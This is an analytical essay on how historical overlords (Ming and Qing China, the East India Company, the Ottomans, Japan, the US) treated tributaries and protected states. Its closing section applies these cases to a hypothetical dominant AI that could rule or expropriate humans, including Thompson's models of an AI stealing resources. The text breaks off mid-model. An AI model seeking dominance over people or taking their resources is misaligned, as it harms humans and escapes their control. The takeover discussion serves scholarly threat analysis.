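Hui takes the second view, and she starts much earlier than Kang does. The Han dynasty ruled northern Vietnam and northern Korea as provinces about two thousand years ago, so later emperors thought of conquest as recovering lost land. The Song dynasty invaded Vietnam in 981 and 1077, failed both times and agreed on a border in 1078. The Mongols forced Vietnam to submit in 1257, then invaded twice more in the 1280s and lost. In Korea, the Sui dynasty's campaigns between 598 and 614 provoked rebellions that helped bring down the dynasty. Hui argues that each new dynasty had to learn for itself that these countries were not worth conquering before it settled for tribute.

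She also reinterprets Kang's cultural argument. Vietnam and Korea borrowed China's centralised bureaucracy, which Kang treats as part of the common culture that kept them at peace. But that bureaucracy could also raise taxes and large, disciplined armies, so becoming more like China made both countries harder for China to conquer.

Yunnan, on Vietnam's northern border, shows what could happen to a neighbour that couldn't resist. The Mongols conquered its kingdom of Dali in 1253, and when the Ming took the region from the Mongols, no restored kingdom was strong enough to drive them out. The Ming ruled at first through native chieftains, but tightened their control after each rebellion and gradually replaced the chieftains with appointed officials. They also sent in millions of Chinese settlers, who came to outnumber the local people. In the terms of the cost-of-rule model, the chieftains lost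 their autonomy as officials and settlers made direct rule less wasteful.

Yuan-kang Wang puts more weight on relative power at a given moment, concluding in *Explaining the Tribute System* (2016) that the system was "mainly a function of power". When China's Song dynasty faced the Liao, a northern empire of roughly equal strength, the two treated each other as formal equals. When the Jin, also from the north, later became stronger than the Song, the Song became its vassal. Confucian ideas about rank were available throughout, so they can't explain on their own why China's position varied between superior, equal and inferior.

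For the Ming period, Wang compares numbers of troops and horses, grain production, government budgets and internal rebellions. Hui reports his finding that Ming power declined steeply after the Mongols defeated its army at Tumu in 1449 and was at its lowest from 1549 to 1644. One of Kang's best examples dates from this last period. When Japan invaded Korea in 1592, the Ming sent an army to defend it and refused a Japanese demand for four Korean provinces. After the Japanese left in 1598, the Ming took its soldiers home. Kang thinks it could have kept Korea if it had wanted to. By Wang's figures, the war had already cost more than 7.8 million taels of silver, about two years of state income. The case fits both explanations, because the Ming probably had no wish to annex Korea and couldn't have afforded to either.

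Kang also tells his critics that if China had wanted Vietnam but lacked the strength to take it, there should be records of officials arguing that an invasion would be futile. Hui points to the 1420s, when the emperor who gave up Vietnam cited the burden it had been to the Han dynasty. But Kang and colleagues report that in the following centuries the court discussed Vietnam as an accepted country and did not debate whether it could be conquered. Kang takes this lack of debate as a sign of legitimacy, but officials also have no need to keep debating a question that a disastrous war has settled. Hui quotes the scholar Alex Vuving, who calls the peace "the institutionalization of the memories of war". If he is right, a lesson about the burdens of war gradually became a norm, which later officials may have followed without weighing those burdens themselves.

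### Three invasions as tests

In 1400 Hồ Quý Ly deposed Vietnam's king, whose Trần dynasty China had formally recognized, and founded a new dynasty. A member of the Trần family appealed to the Ming court, which sent an envoy with troops to restore a Trần king. Vietnamese forces ambushed them just over the border and wiped them out. The Yongle emperor responded with an army of 215,000 and annexed Vietnam in 1407. His father, the founder of the Ming dynasty, had named Vietnam among the countries his descendants were not to invade.

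Kang and colleagues stress that the first request came from Vietnam. That explains why Chinese troops crossed the border, but not why they stayed for two decades. A rebel leader, Lê Lợi, eventually forced them out. The Ming defeated him so badly in 1422 that he asked for peace, but by 1427 he controlled the whole country except Hanoi and had beaten the armies sent to relieve it. The Ming then withdrew all 86,000 men.

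The occupation therefore mainly supports the view that China let tributaries govern themselves because ruling them directly was difficult. A norm of restraint didn't prevent the annexation, and armed resistance ended it. Tribute did make it easier to stop fighting, because Lê Lợi immediately offered to be a vassal and the emperor could claim to be appointing him to take charge of the country temporarily. The Ming recognised him as king in 1431.

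A century later the Ming got its way in Vietnam without a battle. In 1540 it assembled 100,000 men on the border to punish Mạc Đăng Dung, whose family had taken power from the Lê. He and forty officials crawled across the border bareheaded, gave up a little territory and accepted a lower rank than the Lê had held. The army then withdrew and the Mạc kept governing. China cared a great deal about the ceremony and very little about who collected the taxes, so the two sides could strike a bargain that left Vietnamese self-rule almost intact.

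The Manchu invasions of Korea are a harder test for Kang. Korea was a loyal tributary of the Ming when the Manchus began to challenge the dynasty. In 1627 the Manchus invaded and made Korea accept them as an elder brother. In 1636 their ruler, Hong Taiji, proclaimed himself emperor, and when Korea refused to recognise the title he invaded again. King Injo surrendered early in 1637, after a siege of less than two months, and kowtowed to Hong Taiji. Injo had to break with the Ming, supply troops for the war against them, give up two sons as hostages, pay heavy tribute and promise not to build new fortifications.

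A review of Kang's book from the USC US-China Institute points out that the tribute system had no way to recognise a change in relative power except war. In 1637 this was a disaster for Korea, because the emperor it considered legitimate was no longer the strongest one nearby. The Manchu invasions are evidence that power mattered, but Korea's acceptance of the old hierarchy helped to cause them.

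But the Manchus' treatment of Korea is hard to reconcile with Hui's argument. They had won quickly, and Korea had shown no ability to throw them out as Vietnam had thrown out the Ming. They still left the king on his throne and his officials in charge of the country. Part of the reason was surely that they needed their soldiers for the war in China and had few to spare for governing Korea. London Korean Links' *Remaking the Chinese Empire*, a summary of a book by the historian Yuanchong Wang, explains that the Manchu regime also used its relations with Korea to present itself as the civilised centre of the world. For that it needed a foreign king who sent envoys to acknowledge the new emperor, which a conquered province couldn't have provided.

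Many educated Koreans never believed in the Qing's right to rule. They regarded the Qing's Manchu rulers as barbarians, and some kept dating private writings by the reign of the last Ming emperor long after his death. In 1704 the Korean court built an altar to the Ming emperor who had sent help against Japan. Peace with the Qing still lasted more than two centuries. Korea had to acknowledge the Qing in public, but the peace did not depend on what Koreans privately believed.

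China invaded Vietnam in 1788 to rescue the Lê dynasty from a rebel leader, Nguyễn Huệ, after the king's mother appealed to Beijing. According to the historian Keith Taylor, whom Kang and colleagues quote, the Qianlong emperor did not want territory but took his duty as an overlord seriously. His troops put the king back in his palace and were preparing to withdraw when Nguyễn Huệ attacked in early 1789 and drove them into and across the Red River. Kang and colleagues write that the Chinese "left immediately", which understates the defeat. Its scale is uncertain, because Chinese records mention 8,000 soldiers, of whom about 5,000 came back, while Vietnamese records suggest that the Qing sent 200,000.

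The decision to invade Vietnam is evidence that legitimacy mattered, since Qianlong had little to gain except his standing as an overlord who protects his vassals. But the war ended when Nguyễn Huệ sent apologies and tribute, and the Qing recognised him in place of the king they had just restored. This suggests that the burden of fighting mattered too. The emperor was willing to send a limited expedition to help a lawful vassal, but not to fight a long war.

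On these occasions Vietnam came close to meeting the stricter of the two standards for self-rule, because it could make China back down. The republican objection is weaker when the overlord has tried to take over and failed. Korea did almost as well in everyday government, but after 1637 it had no comparable way to defend the self-rule it kept. This mattered little while the Qing wanted only recognition and a quiet border.

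### The end of the tributary order

In the 1870s Japan had a new central government that was building a modern army and wanted clear borders. In 1875 it ordered Ryukyu to stop sending tribute to China, and in 1879 it removed the king and turned the islands into a prefecture. China protested and asked Ulysses Grant, the former US president, to mediate, but it was too weak to prevent the annexation. Satsuma had kept the kingdom in place to trade with China. Japan had signed its own treaty with China in 1871, so it no longer needed the kingdom for trade, and leaving the king with two overlords gave China a claim to the islands.

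Qing officials feared that Korea would be next. As Chen describes, they first relied on persuasion, encouraging Korea to sign treaties with the United States, Britain, Germany and others so that these powers would help hold Japan back. In 1882, soldiers in Seoul mutinied and attacked the Japanese legation. China sent about 3,000 troops, seized the king's father, who had taken power during the mutiny, and held him in China for three years. It kept soldiers in Seoul and imposed a trade agreement that called Korea a dependency and gave Chinese merchants special rights.

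In 1884 Chinese troops crushed a coup in Seoul by reformers who had Japanese support. Yuan Shikai, an officer who had helped put it down, was China's resident there from 1885 to 1894. He interfered in Korean customs, loans and telegraph lines, tried to keep the king from sending his own diplomats abroad, and plotted to replace him. Chen rightly treats Yuan's position as an exception to China's practice of staying out of its tributaries' internal affairs, but it came when China had more reason to interfere than ever before.

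For two centuries a self-governing Korea had been a safe neighbour for the Qing, and ruling it directly would have cost them money and gained them little. Once Japan could take Korea, leaving it alone meant risking a hostile army on the border of Manchuria, the dynasty's homeland. Vattel thought that a nation with a bad protector could look for a better one, but in Korea the appearance of another possible overlord led the Qing to tighten their hold.

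The other tributaries could do nothing to restrain China. Chen notes that each had a separate tie to the emperor and that they had never formed an alliance. By 1885 Japan had taken Ryukyu and France had taken Vietnam, so China had few other tributaries left whose trust it could lose by mistreating Korea.

In 1894 the Korean government asked China for troops to help put down a peasant rebellion. Japan sent troops too, and China and Japan went to war over control of Korea. Japan won, and the Treaty of Shimonoseki ended Korea's tribute to China in 1895. Ten years later Korea became a Japanese protectorate.

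## Did protectorates and vassal states elsewhere keep their self-rule?

Japan annexed Korea five years after making it a protectorate. In India, hereditary princes still ruled about 45 per cent of the land when the British left in 1947, although Britain had been able to overpower any of them for more than a century. Korea and the princely states had all given up control of their defence and foreign relations, so those terms alone can't explain why their fates were so different.

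India is a good place to look for an explanation because hundreds of states there had the same overlord, whose policy on annexation changed more than once.

### The subsidiary alliance

The East India Company, which governed Britain's Indian territories until 1858, brought many states under its control through treaties called subsidiary alliances. Lord Wellesley, governor-general from 1798 to 1805, used them widely. Each ruler agreed to stop dealing with other powers on his own, to accept a British agent, called a resident, at his court, and to pay for Company troops stationed in his territory. In return, the Company promised to defend him and let him govern his own subjects.

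This protection was dangerous because the subsidy was fixed, while a ruler's revenue rose and fell with the harvest. If he fell behind, he could borrow or tax his farmers harder, and if he still couldn't pay, the Company took some of his districts instead. He then had less revenue and often a smaller army, while the Company had a garrison inside his borders and a permanent income to pay for it.

*Direct versus Indirect Colonial Rule in India* (Iyer 2010) traces how Britain acquired the land that is now 269 Indian districts. Britain conquered 176 of them. Indian rulers ceded or granted another 61, usually because they owed debts or tribute, and Britain acquired 56 of those 61 before 1806.

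Thomas Munro, a Company officer, argued in 1817 that the system also made Indian governments weak and oppressive. Foreign troops protected a ruler from revolt, so he had less reason to care what his subjects thought of him. The Company could then complain that he governed badly.

### Awadh from 1801 to 1856

Awadh, a rich state on the Ganges plain that the British called Oudh, went through all of this. Its ruler, Saadat Ali Khan, owed the Company 7.6 million rupees a year under a treaty of 1798. Wellesley then demanded that he pay for more troops. In 1801, under heavy pressure, Saadat Ali Khan signed a new treaty that replaced the subsidy with land. He gave up about half his territory, land that brought in about 13.5 million rupees a year, and disbanded most of his own army.

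The treaty let him keep governing the other half, but required him to do so in a way "conducive to the prosperity of his subjects", as Iyer quotes it. With no neutral judge, the Company decided in practice whether he was keeping this promise, and it stood to gain by finding that he wasn't.

Awadh had once been a useful buffer for the Company. Between 1765 and 1818, as Iyer describes, British policy was to keep a "ring fence" of other states between the Company's lands and the powerful Marathas and Sikhs. But after 1801 the Company's territory surrounded Awadh on three sides, and in 1818 the Company finished defeating the Marathas. Awadh's rulers stayed loyal and lent the Company large sums, but their state no longer served as a buffer.

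An 1837 treaty seemed to limit the Company's power over Awadh. It allowed British officers to take over the administration if misrule became severe, but required them to preserve local institutions so that the king could eventually regain control. The Company's directors in London rejected the treaty. The government in India told the king only that it had dropped a clause about extra troops, so he still believed the rest was in force.

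Lord Dalhousie became governor-general in 1848. In a private letter that year, quoted by Iyer, Dalhousie wrote that Awadh and Hyderabad were "on the highroad to be taken under our management". William Sleeman, the resident at Awadh's court, later reported serious disorder there but opposed annexation and warned that it might provoke a mutiny. Dalhousie annexed Awadh in February 1856. The king, Wajid Ali Shah, refused to sign over his government, and the Company took it without a battle.

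Bad government doesn't explain when the Company took what it did or how much it took, though Awadh may well have been badly governed. Iyer finds that areas under direct British rule had more rain than the princely states (about 1,503 millimetres a year against 1,079) and less barren land. Land revenue was the government's largest source of income, so it makes sense that the Company picked the better farmland.

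### The doctrine of lapse and the revolt of 1857

Dalhousie's most controversial policy was the doctrine of lapse. Under Hindu custom, a ruler without a son could adopt one, and earlier governors-general had usually recognised the adopted heir. Unless there was a strong political reason to recognise the heir, Dalhousie refused and annexed the ruler's state.

Iyer counts 26 cases between 1819 and 1847 in which a ruler died without a natural heir, and only one led to annexation by lapse. Eight more rulers died this way under Dalhousie, who wanted to annex all eight states. Britain kept four of them, Satara, Sambalpur, Jhansi and Nagpur. The Company's directors overruled him on Karauli, his successor gave back Ajaigarh, and Chhatarpur passed to a nephew of the ruler. Orchha had an earlier agreement that allowed it to adopt an heir, so in that case a written term protected a weak state, as Vattel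 had hoped.

Britain annexed 34 districts between 1848 and 1856, 28 of them through lapse or on a charge of misrule. By then the Company rarely needed to fight for land. It had made itself the judge of which heirs were lawful and which rulers were competent, and no other state could challenge its decisions.

In 1857 Indian soldiers in the Company's army mutinied, and the revolt spread across northern India, with Awadh as one of its centres. Many princes outside the rebel areas sent the British troops and supplies or sheltered Europeans. The British took until the end of 1858 to put the revolt down. The Crown then took over from the Company, and Queen Victoria proclaimed, "We desire no extension of our present territorial possessions." Her government also promised to recognise adopted heirs. Between 1857 and 1884 another 16 rulers died without natural heirs, and Britain annexed none of their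 states.

The British kept this pledge for almost 90 years. In Iyer's data, they gained only one more district, through a land exchange with the ruler of Gwalior. Awadh did not get its king back, however. The rebels had made annexation look dangerous, but the princes who had stayed loyal got most of the benefit.

Britain still interfered. It reserved the right to correct serious abuses, and between 1858 and 1947 it deposed a ruler in 21 of the 71 states that Iyer studies. It usually put a relative on the throne, or ran the state for a while before handing it back. This looks much like the temporary punishments in Padró i Miquel and Yared's model of indirect control. Many princes did fairly well by the first of the two standards, self-rule in practice, since they ran their own courts, taxes and schools. They did badly by the second, because few could have stopped Britain from removing them.

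The states' self-rule also depended on Britain staying in India. When it left in 1947, its treaties with them lapsed, and they were legally independent again. They had small armies and hardly any foreign relations, and India or Pakistan surrounded most of them. Nearly all quickly joined one or the other, some under threat of force. Hyderabad, the largest, held out until the Indian army invaded it in September 1948. By 1950 India had brought all the states within its borders under its ordinary administration. It paid the former rulers pensions until 1971.

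### Were the princes' subjects better off?

A state can keep its own ruler without its people benefiting. Iyer therefore asks whether areas ruled by princes ended up with better public services than areas ruled by the British. The British had chosen the better land, so a simple comparison would be misleading.

She avoids this problem by using the doctrine of lapse as a natural experiment. Whether a ruler died without an heir between 1848 and 1856 was largely luck, and it shouldn't affect how many villages had schools more than a century later, except by bringing in British rule.

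Iyer looks only at districts that Britain had not annexed before 1848. Where the ruler died without an heir under Dalhousie, the share of villages with a middle school was later 6.1 percentage points lower, averaged over 1981 and 1991. Such a death made annexation about 67 percentage points more likely, so dividing 6.1 by 0.67 gives an estimate that direct rule lowered the share by about 9 points. Only about a quarter of villages had a middle school, so this is a shortfall of about 37 per cent relative to the overall share.

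By the same method, directly ruled districts had 70 per cent fewer villages with a basic health centre (a "subcentre") and 46 per cent fewer with a good road. Their infant mortality was about a third higher in 1991. Direct rule gave no clear advantage in farming once Iyer accounted for which land was chosen for direct rule. A Cato Institute research brief that uses her approach reports that directly ruled districts had about 48 per cent fewer night lights per person in 1993, a rough sign of lower incomes.

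These large effects are based on only eight states whose rulers died without an heir under Dalhousie. In Iyer's test for small samples, the overall shortfall in public goods is right at the usual threshold of statistical significance (p = 0.05), and it shrinks by about three quarters when she compares districts within the same modern Indian state. Her most convincing check uses rulers' deaths without heirs from 1858 to 1884, when Britain no longer annexed states for this reason. These deaths had no clear effect on public goods as a whole.

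Part of the explanation may be that princes stayed in power longer. The average state in her data had four or five rulers between 1858 and 1947, while British India had 24 governors-general. In 1936, two thirds of British district officers had been in their posts for less than a year. Princes also knew they could lose their thrones if they governed badly enough to cause widespread protest. States where Britain had deposed a ruler showed no significant advantage over British districts, which suggests the quality of the ruler mattered.

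Iyer and Weir (2024), in *The Colonial Legacy in India*, re-examined the same measures using newer census data and found that the gaps in schools, health centres and roads had disappeared by 2001 and did not return. They credit Indian government programmes that aimed to equalise access. They also report mixed results from other researchers, some of whom found more private investment and less land inequality in areas that Britain had ruled directly.

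So keeping a local ruler probably helped many ordinary Indians for a time. But the comparison is between two kinds of British control, so it doesn't show how either would compare with independence. It also complicates the republican view, because the threat that made the princes insecure may have been one reason they served their subjects well.

### Ottoman vassals

Ragusa's bargain with the sultan lasted much longer than the princes' bargain with Britain. The city's tribute reached 12,500 ducats in 1481 and then stayed there, whereas the dominant state in Fearon's model keeps asking for a little more. Ragusa was useful to the empire as a way to trade with Christian Europe, even in wartime, and it was too small to threaten anyone.

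In 1699, when a peace treaty was about to give the rival republic of Venice a land border with Ragusa, the Ragusans kept Venice away by letting the Ottomans have a strip of coast on each side of their territory. But Ottoman protection failed against France, a great power that the sultan could not or would not fight. French troops occupied the city in 1806, and France abolished the republic in 1808.

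Moldavia and Wallachia, two principalities in what is now mostly Romania, had a similar arrangement on a larger scale. They began paying tribute in the fifteenth century. Their nobles, the boyars, normally chose each prince from a native family and the sultan confirmed the choice, though he intervened more over time.

The Ottomans largely ended this practice in the early eighteenth century because they no longer trusted the native princes. In 1711 Dimitrie Cantemir of Moldavia joined Peter the Great of Russia in a war against them and lost. In 1714 the Ottomans executed Constantin Brâncoveanu of Wallachia, whom they suspected of dealing with their enemies. They began appointing princes from the Phanariots, a group of wealthy Greek-speaking families in Constantinople, in Moldavia in 1711 and in Wallachia in 1716.

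A Phanariot paid heavily for his throne and might lose it within two or three years. Constantine Mavrocordatos reigned ten times in the two countries. Short reigns gave a prince good reason to tax people as hard as he could. Iyer describes the opposite incentive in India's more stable princely states.

Even so, the sultan did not turn the principalities into ordinary provinces. They kept their own laws, church and landowning class. The Romanian historian P. P. Panaitescu argued that the Ottomans got more out of the principalities by ruling through princes than they would have by governing directly, which fits the cost view well.

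The boyars regained native princes in 1822. Greeks, some of them led by a Phanariot officer, had risen against the empire a year earlier, and the sultan now trusted the Phanariots even less than the boyars. Russia's victory over the Ottomans in 1829 gave the principalities much wider self-government, though Russia then interfered in them itself. They united in 1859 and won recognition as independent Romania in 1878, after another Russian victory.

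Russia had therefore cost them self-rule in 1711 and helped them gain independence later. The main difference was that Russia lost the first war and won the later ones. What a vassal gains or loses by seeking a second protector depends largely on whether that protector wins.

### Korea's five years as a protectorate

By 1905, no foreign power would back Korea against Japan. Japan had beaten China ten years earlier and had just beaten Russia, which accepted Japan's paramount interests in Korea in the peace treaty. Britain, Japan's ally, accepted them too. In an 1882 treaty with Korea, the United States had promised its good offices if another power treated Korea unjustly, but President Theodore Roosevelt did not intervene.

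In November 1905, with Japanese soldiers around the palace, Korean ministers signed a treaty that gave Japan control of Korea's foreign relations. A Japanese resident-general, Itō Hirobumi, arrived to run them. Emperor Kojong never accepted the treaty as valid. In 1907 he secretly sent envoys to a peace conference in The Hague to protest, but the conference refused to seat them because Korea no longer had the right to conduct diplomacy.

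Japan used this protest as a reason to take more control, and made Kojong abdicate in favour of his son. A new agreement in July 1907 gave the resident-general authority over laws and senior appointments, and Japan disbanded the Korean army a few days later. Many former soldiers joined a guerrilla war in which Japanese forces, by their own count, killed more than 17,000 people. In 1909 Japan took over the courts, and in August 1910 it annexed the country. Korea had lost control of its foreign policy first, then of succession, internal law and defence, and each loss had made the next harder to resist.

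The guerrillas made Korea expensive to rule, but Korea did not regain its self-government. Japan had wanted to keep rivals out of Korea since the 1870s, and its leaders seem to have decided that full control was worth the burden. Korean resistance also gave them less reason to rely on a local government. The British could reward Indian princes who had helped them, but Korea had hardly any independent authority left for Japan to reward.

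### Protected states that survived

Tonga, a Pacific kingdom, became a British protected state in 1900, a year after Germany gave up its claims there. Britain took charge of foreign affairs, and in 1905 it pressed the king into promising to follow its agent's advice on important domestic matters. But Tonga kept its monarchy, its constitution and its ban on selling land to foreigners, and it took back full control of its foreign relations in 1970. Britain probably had little to gain from governing a few remote islands itself, since they already had a working government and no rival power was nearby.

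Bhutan agreed in 1910 to let Britain guide its foreign relations. Britain promised to stay out of Bhutan's internal affairs and doubled the subsidy it already paid. In 1949 independent India took over Britain's role on similar terms. Bhutan joined the United Nations in 1971, and a new treaty in 2007 dropped the guidance clause.

Sikkim, Bhutan's neighbour in the Himalayas, began in a similar position but lost its statehood. A 1950 treaty gave India control of its defence, foreign relations and communications. In 1973 serious unrest broke out against the ruler, whose opponents included much of the Nepali-speaking majority. Indian troops disarmed his palace guard in April 1975, and in a hurried referendum, official results showed about 97 per cent in favour of abolishing the monarchy and joining India.

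Sikkim and Bhutan both lay between India and China, so their position can't explain why only Bhutan survived. Sikkim had given up more of its self-rule, and its population was divided, so India could find local allies against the ruler. It also had no seat at the United Nations. Bhutan's membership wouldn't have stopped an Indian army, but it would have made annexation much more awkward to explain.

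The Compacts of Free Association are a current form of protection, with written terms for leaving. The United States signed them with the Marshall Islands and the Federated States of Micronesia, effective in 1986, and with Palau, effective in 1994. The three countries govern themselves, run their own foreign relations and have seats at the United Nations. The United States is responsible for their defence and can keep other countries' forces out. In return, it gives them money and lets their citizens live and work in the United States.

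Either side can end a compact, and an island state does so through a vote of its people. This comes closer to the republican standard than anything the Indian princes had. But if the Marshall Islands or Micronesia left, the United States would keep some defence rights there under separate agreements, which last until both sides agree to end them. The islands also depend heavily on American money, and in 2024 Congress approved about $7 billion for the three states over 20 years. None of them has tried to leave, so nobody knows how the United States would respond.

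| Case | Dates | Powers ceded | Outcome | Apparent cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awadh | 1801–1856 | Defence, foreign policy, half its land | Britain annexed it | Valuable land; no longer needed as a buffer |
| Princely states left after the revolt | 1858–1947 | Defence, foreign policy; Britain could depose rulers | Internal self-rule, then absorption by India or Pakistan | Fear of another revolt; later, Britain's departure |
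| Ragusa | 1458–1808 | Tribute, some supervision of trade | Self-rule until France abolished it | Useful for trade and harmless |
| Moldavia and Wallachia | 15th century–1878 | Tribute, foreign policy; choice of prince from 1711 and 1716 to 1822 | Independence as Romania | Ottoman distrust of native princes; later, Russian victories |
| Korea | 1905–1910 | Foreign policy, then succession, laws and army | Japan annexed it | No rival power willing to help |
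| Tonga | 1900–1970 | Foreign policy, some internal influence | Full independence | Little for Britain to gain |
| Bhutan | 1910–2007 | Guidance on foreign policy | Full independence | Few powers ceded; international recognition |
| Sikkim | 1950–1975 | Defence, foreign policy, communications | India absorbed it | Revolt against the ruler; sensitive border |
| Compact states | 1986 or 1994 to now | Defence | Self-rule continues | The US wants military access, not territory |

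### Harsher treaties for American Indians

Single cases like these can't show how terms usually change as one side grows stronger. The treaties between the United States and American Indian nations are better evidence because there were many of them over a long period. Spirling (2012), in *U.S. Treaty Making with American Indians*, collected almost 600 such agreements from 1784 to 1911. He used software to measure how similar their wording was, then placed each one on a scale of harshness with the help of treaties that historians already knew to be mild or severe.

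Spirling found that US agreements with Indian nations became harsher in the 1820s, as the United States grew stronger and the Indian nations weaker. He found little sign that the terms changed after 1871, which historians often treat as the turning point. In that year Congress took away the president's power to make treaties with Indian nations, though it agreed to honour the roughly 368 already ratified, as American Indian magazine's *1871* recounts.

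Plains Humanities, a reference site on the Great Plains, gives a similar chronology. The colonial powers first made treaties because they couldn't defeat the Indian nations. After 1812 the balance of population shifted toward the settlers, who used treaties to acquire land, often through fraud and duress. The War of 1812 also ended most British support for Indian nations in the Great Lakes region, so the harsher terms came soon after those nations lost a rival power to turn to.

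By 1861 some treaties no longer set any limits. A treaty the Arapaho and Cheyenne signed that year let the president, with the approval of Congress, change any provision of their earlier treaties. This was an extreme version of the residual decision rights in Lake's theory.

Spirling concludes that specific institutions make little difference to a weak party facing overwhelming power. His evidence supports a narrower claim, because the reform of 1871 only changed which American officials dealt with Indian nations and gave those nations no new means of enforcing anything. The Cherokee provide a better test of enforcement. In 1832 the US Supreme Court ruled in their favour against the state of Georgia, and Chief Justice John Marshall cited Vattel's view that a weak nation doesn't lose its right of self-government by accepting protection. Neither Georgia nor President Andrew Jackson would honour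 the principle. The army forced the Cherokee west in 1838, and thousands died.

### States that nobody counted

These cases are all well known, so they are a doubtful guide to how often protected states survive. A sultanate that disappeared in 1860 is easier to forget than Tonga or Bhutan, which have embassies and national histories. Griffiths (2025) recalls that he and fellow political scientist Charles Butcher began their dataset of vanished states with a book about the stamps of nineteenth-century countries that no longer exist.

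The standard list of states in political science, from the Correlates of War project, has 23 entries for 1820, all in Europe and the Americas. To qualify, a state generally had to host British and French diplomats of a certain rank. Butcher and Griffiths count about 219 states in their 2025 book, according to *Before Colonization*, a review in Asian Review of Books.

*Codebook International System(s) Dataset (ISD), Version 2* (Butcher and Griffiths, 2020) lists 482 states that existed at some time between 1816 and 2016. Lowering the minimum population from 100,000 to 10,000, along with further research, added 120 states to the previous version. All but two of these had ended by 1911. A study that left them out would make small states look much safer than they were.

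But some states in this dataset kept governing themselves after the date given for their end. Butcher and Griffiths date Tonga's end to 1900, when it accepted British protection, though it kept its king and government throughout. They date the end of Jaisalmer, a desert kingdom in western India, to 1818, but its rulers went on running its internal affairs until India became independent. Their categories for how a state ended include colonisation, conquest and unification, with no separate category for becoming a protectorate. We therefore can't use the dataset to work out what share of protectorates kept their own governments.

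Tanisha Fazal's work on "state death" has the same limitation for this question, since it is about when states lose their sovereignty, but it is still useful on causes. Nearly half of the states on the map in 1816 no longer exist, according to E-International Relations' *Interview* with her. Fazal (2004), in *State Death in the International System*, finds that buffer states, which lie between two rivals, are significantly more likely to die than others. Each rival fears that the other will seize the buffer first, and neither can credibly promise to leave it alone. She also finds only a weak link between a state's power and its survival.

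### Which explanations fit

The difficulty of direct rule explains much of why some vassal states kept their self-rule. The British stopped annexing Indian states just after a revolt had shown how dangerous annexation could be, and the Ottomans kept ruling through princes even when they distrusted the native ones. But Dalhousie underestimated the difficulty in Awadh, as Stalin did in Finland, and the king of Awadh gained nothing from Dalhousie's mistake.

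Cost also explains the start of British restraint better than its duration. According to Asian Review of Books, Butcher and Griffiths argue that good transport and communications make it easier for a central government to rule directly. Railways and telegraph lines spread across India after 1858, which should have made annexation more attractive, but Britain left the princes in place. They had become useful allies who supplied soldiers in two world wars and support against Indian nationalists. Breaking a public pledge to one of them would also have alarmed the rest. Lake would expect this kind of restraint from a ruler with many subordinates.

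The effect of rivalry between stronger powers is harder to judge. Ragusa prospered by dealing with both sides, and Romania owed its independence largely to Russian armies. But Fazal's finding suggests that a weak state caught between rivals is usually in more danger, and the Qing had already tightened their hold on Korea because of such rivalry. Tonga's position seems to have been the safest, since the rivals had settled their claims and the remaining power had no great wish to rule. Being useful as a buffer also protects a state only temporarily, and Awadh lost that protection when the East India Company's frontier moved.

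Revolts seldom helped the people who revolted. Vietnam drove out the Ming, but the rebels in Awadh and Korea lost. Most of the gains went to others whom the overlord trusted more afterwards, such as the loyal Indian princes in 1858 and the Romanian boyars in 1822.

Norms against annexation existed before 1945, but they didn't cover everyone. Goettlich (2025), in *Territorial Integrity As an Etiquette of Thieves*, notes that European states took no formal colonies from each other by conquest between 1815 and 1914. In the same period they subjugated peoples across Africa and Asia, whom they called uncivilised. David Strang's *Anomaly and commonplace in European political expansion* (1991) finds that polities Western states recognised as sovereign were much less likely to become colonies. Such norms protected those whom the strong already regarded as members of their society, and made it harder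 for everyone else to play the strong against one another.

Fazal finds that violent state death almost stopped after 1945, and in her book *State Death* she attributes much of this to a norm against conquest that the United States promoted. But in *The Norm Against Conquest and the Survival of States* (2025), a chapter of his book on how states die, the political scientist Douglas Lemke reports that the finding disappears when he leaves out the developed world. In developing countries, he finds a lower risk of death after 1945 only for "territorial contenders", groups that govern territory without diplomatic recognition, and a norm between sovereign states shouldn't protect those groups.

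The norm also seems to work better against some ways of taking territory than others. According to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), an announcement of Altman's book *Taking Territory*, large conquests have become rarer since 1945 but small seizures have continued. India's absorption of Sikkim was larger than these small seizures, but India could cite a referendum, and few governments objected strongly. Sikkim remained part of India even though China refused to recognise the change for almost 30 years.

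## Would a dominant AI have reason to leave humans self-governing?

Overlords who let weak states govern themselves usually needed something from them or expected them to be hard to rule. The Ottoman Empire traded with Christian Europe through Ragusa, and Britain relied on Indian princes for soldiers. A dominant AI might eventually manage without human help, and might also find humans easy to rule. Whether it would still let them govern themselves depends on what it wants and how much of that it could get without them.

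### What the two sides could exchange

In Lake's theory, the dominant side provides order and the subordinate side complies. The most valuable form of order an AI could offer humans is probably protection from other AIs, since people might be unable to defend themselves against a hostile one. The AI could also settle disputes between human governments, for example by checking whether each was keeping an arms treaty when none trusted the others to keep it.

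Humans might gain a lot from these services, but the AI would need a reason to provide them. In return, humans could offer obedience, the goods they produce and resources they give up without a fight. They could also recognise the AI's authority, which might improve its standing with other agents.

Human obedience would save the AI the effort of watching for sabotage or for people secretly building a rival. But it can't save more effort than the AI would need to make humans harmless in some other way. If the AI could easily disarm everyone, it would gain little from their promise to obey.

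Human output would matter most at the start. People make the chips, run the power stations and repair the buildings that AI systems depend on, so an AI that became dominant before robots could do this work would need many people to keep working. Its position would be similar to that of a conqueror with no tax collectors of his own. But it would also have a strong incentive to build robots that could replace these workers.

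Humans control land, mines and factories too, and a peaceful handover would spare the AI a fight that might damage them. But each handover would leave humans with less to bargain with. They could end up like the shrinking state in Fearon's model, which gives up a little territory each year to avoid a war.

Human recognition would be useful to a dominant AI only if another agent cared about it. If several AIs dealt with one another, one that broke its promises to humans might look like a dangerous partner to the others. An AI with no equals would have no one to reassure in this way, unless it expected to meet other powerful agents later.

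### Thompson's four models

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2026) argues that even an AI with no concern for humans would often not take everything from them. He assumes that the AI is far more capable than humans and wants things they own, such as zinc in his running example. Humans are in a fairly strong position in his first model and a weaker one in each later model.

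At first, governments can still punish the AI, for instance by limiting its electricity or computing power. If the AI wants zinc, it can buy it or steal it. It would rather steal, unless it would be punished. So it buys if it believes governments would punish a theft, and that is believable only if punishing the AI would hurt humans less than tolerating the theft. Suppose a theft would do humans 50 units of harm. If punishing the AI would do them 20, they would punish it, so the AI buys. If punishing it would do them 80, perhaps because their hospitals depend on the same AI, they would let the theft go, so the AI steals.

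Thompson then assumes that the AI is too strong for any government to punish but has equally strong rivals that control other areas. If the local AI steals everything, people permanently move part of their zinc production to a rival's area. The local AI can therefore take everything once and much less afterwards, or it can keep taking an amount small enough that people stay. A patient AI does the latter, and Thompson calls the result a "market for theft".

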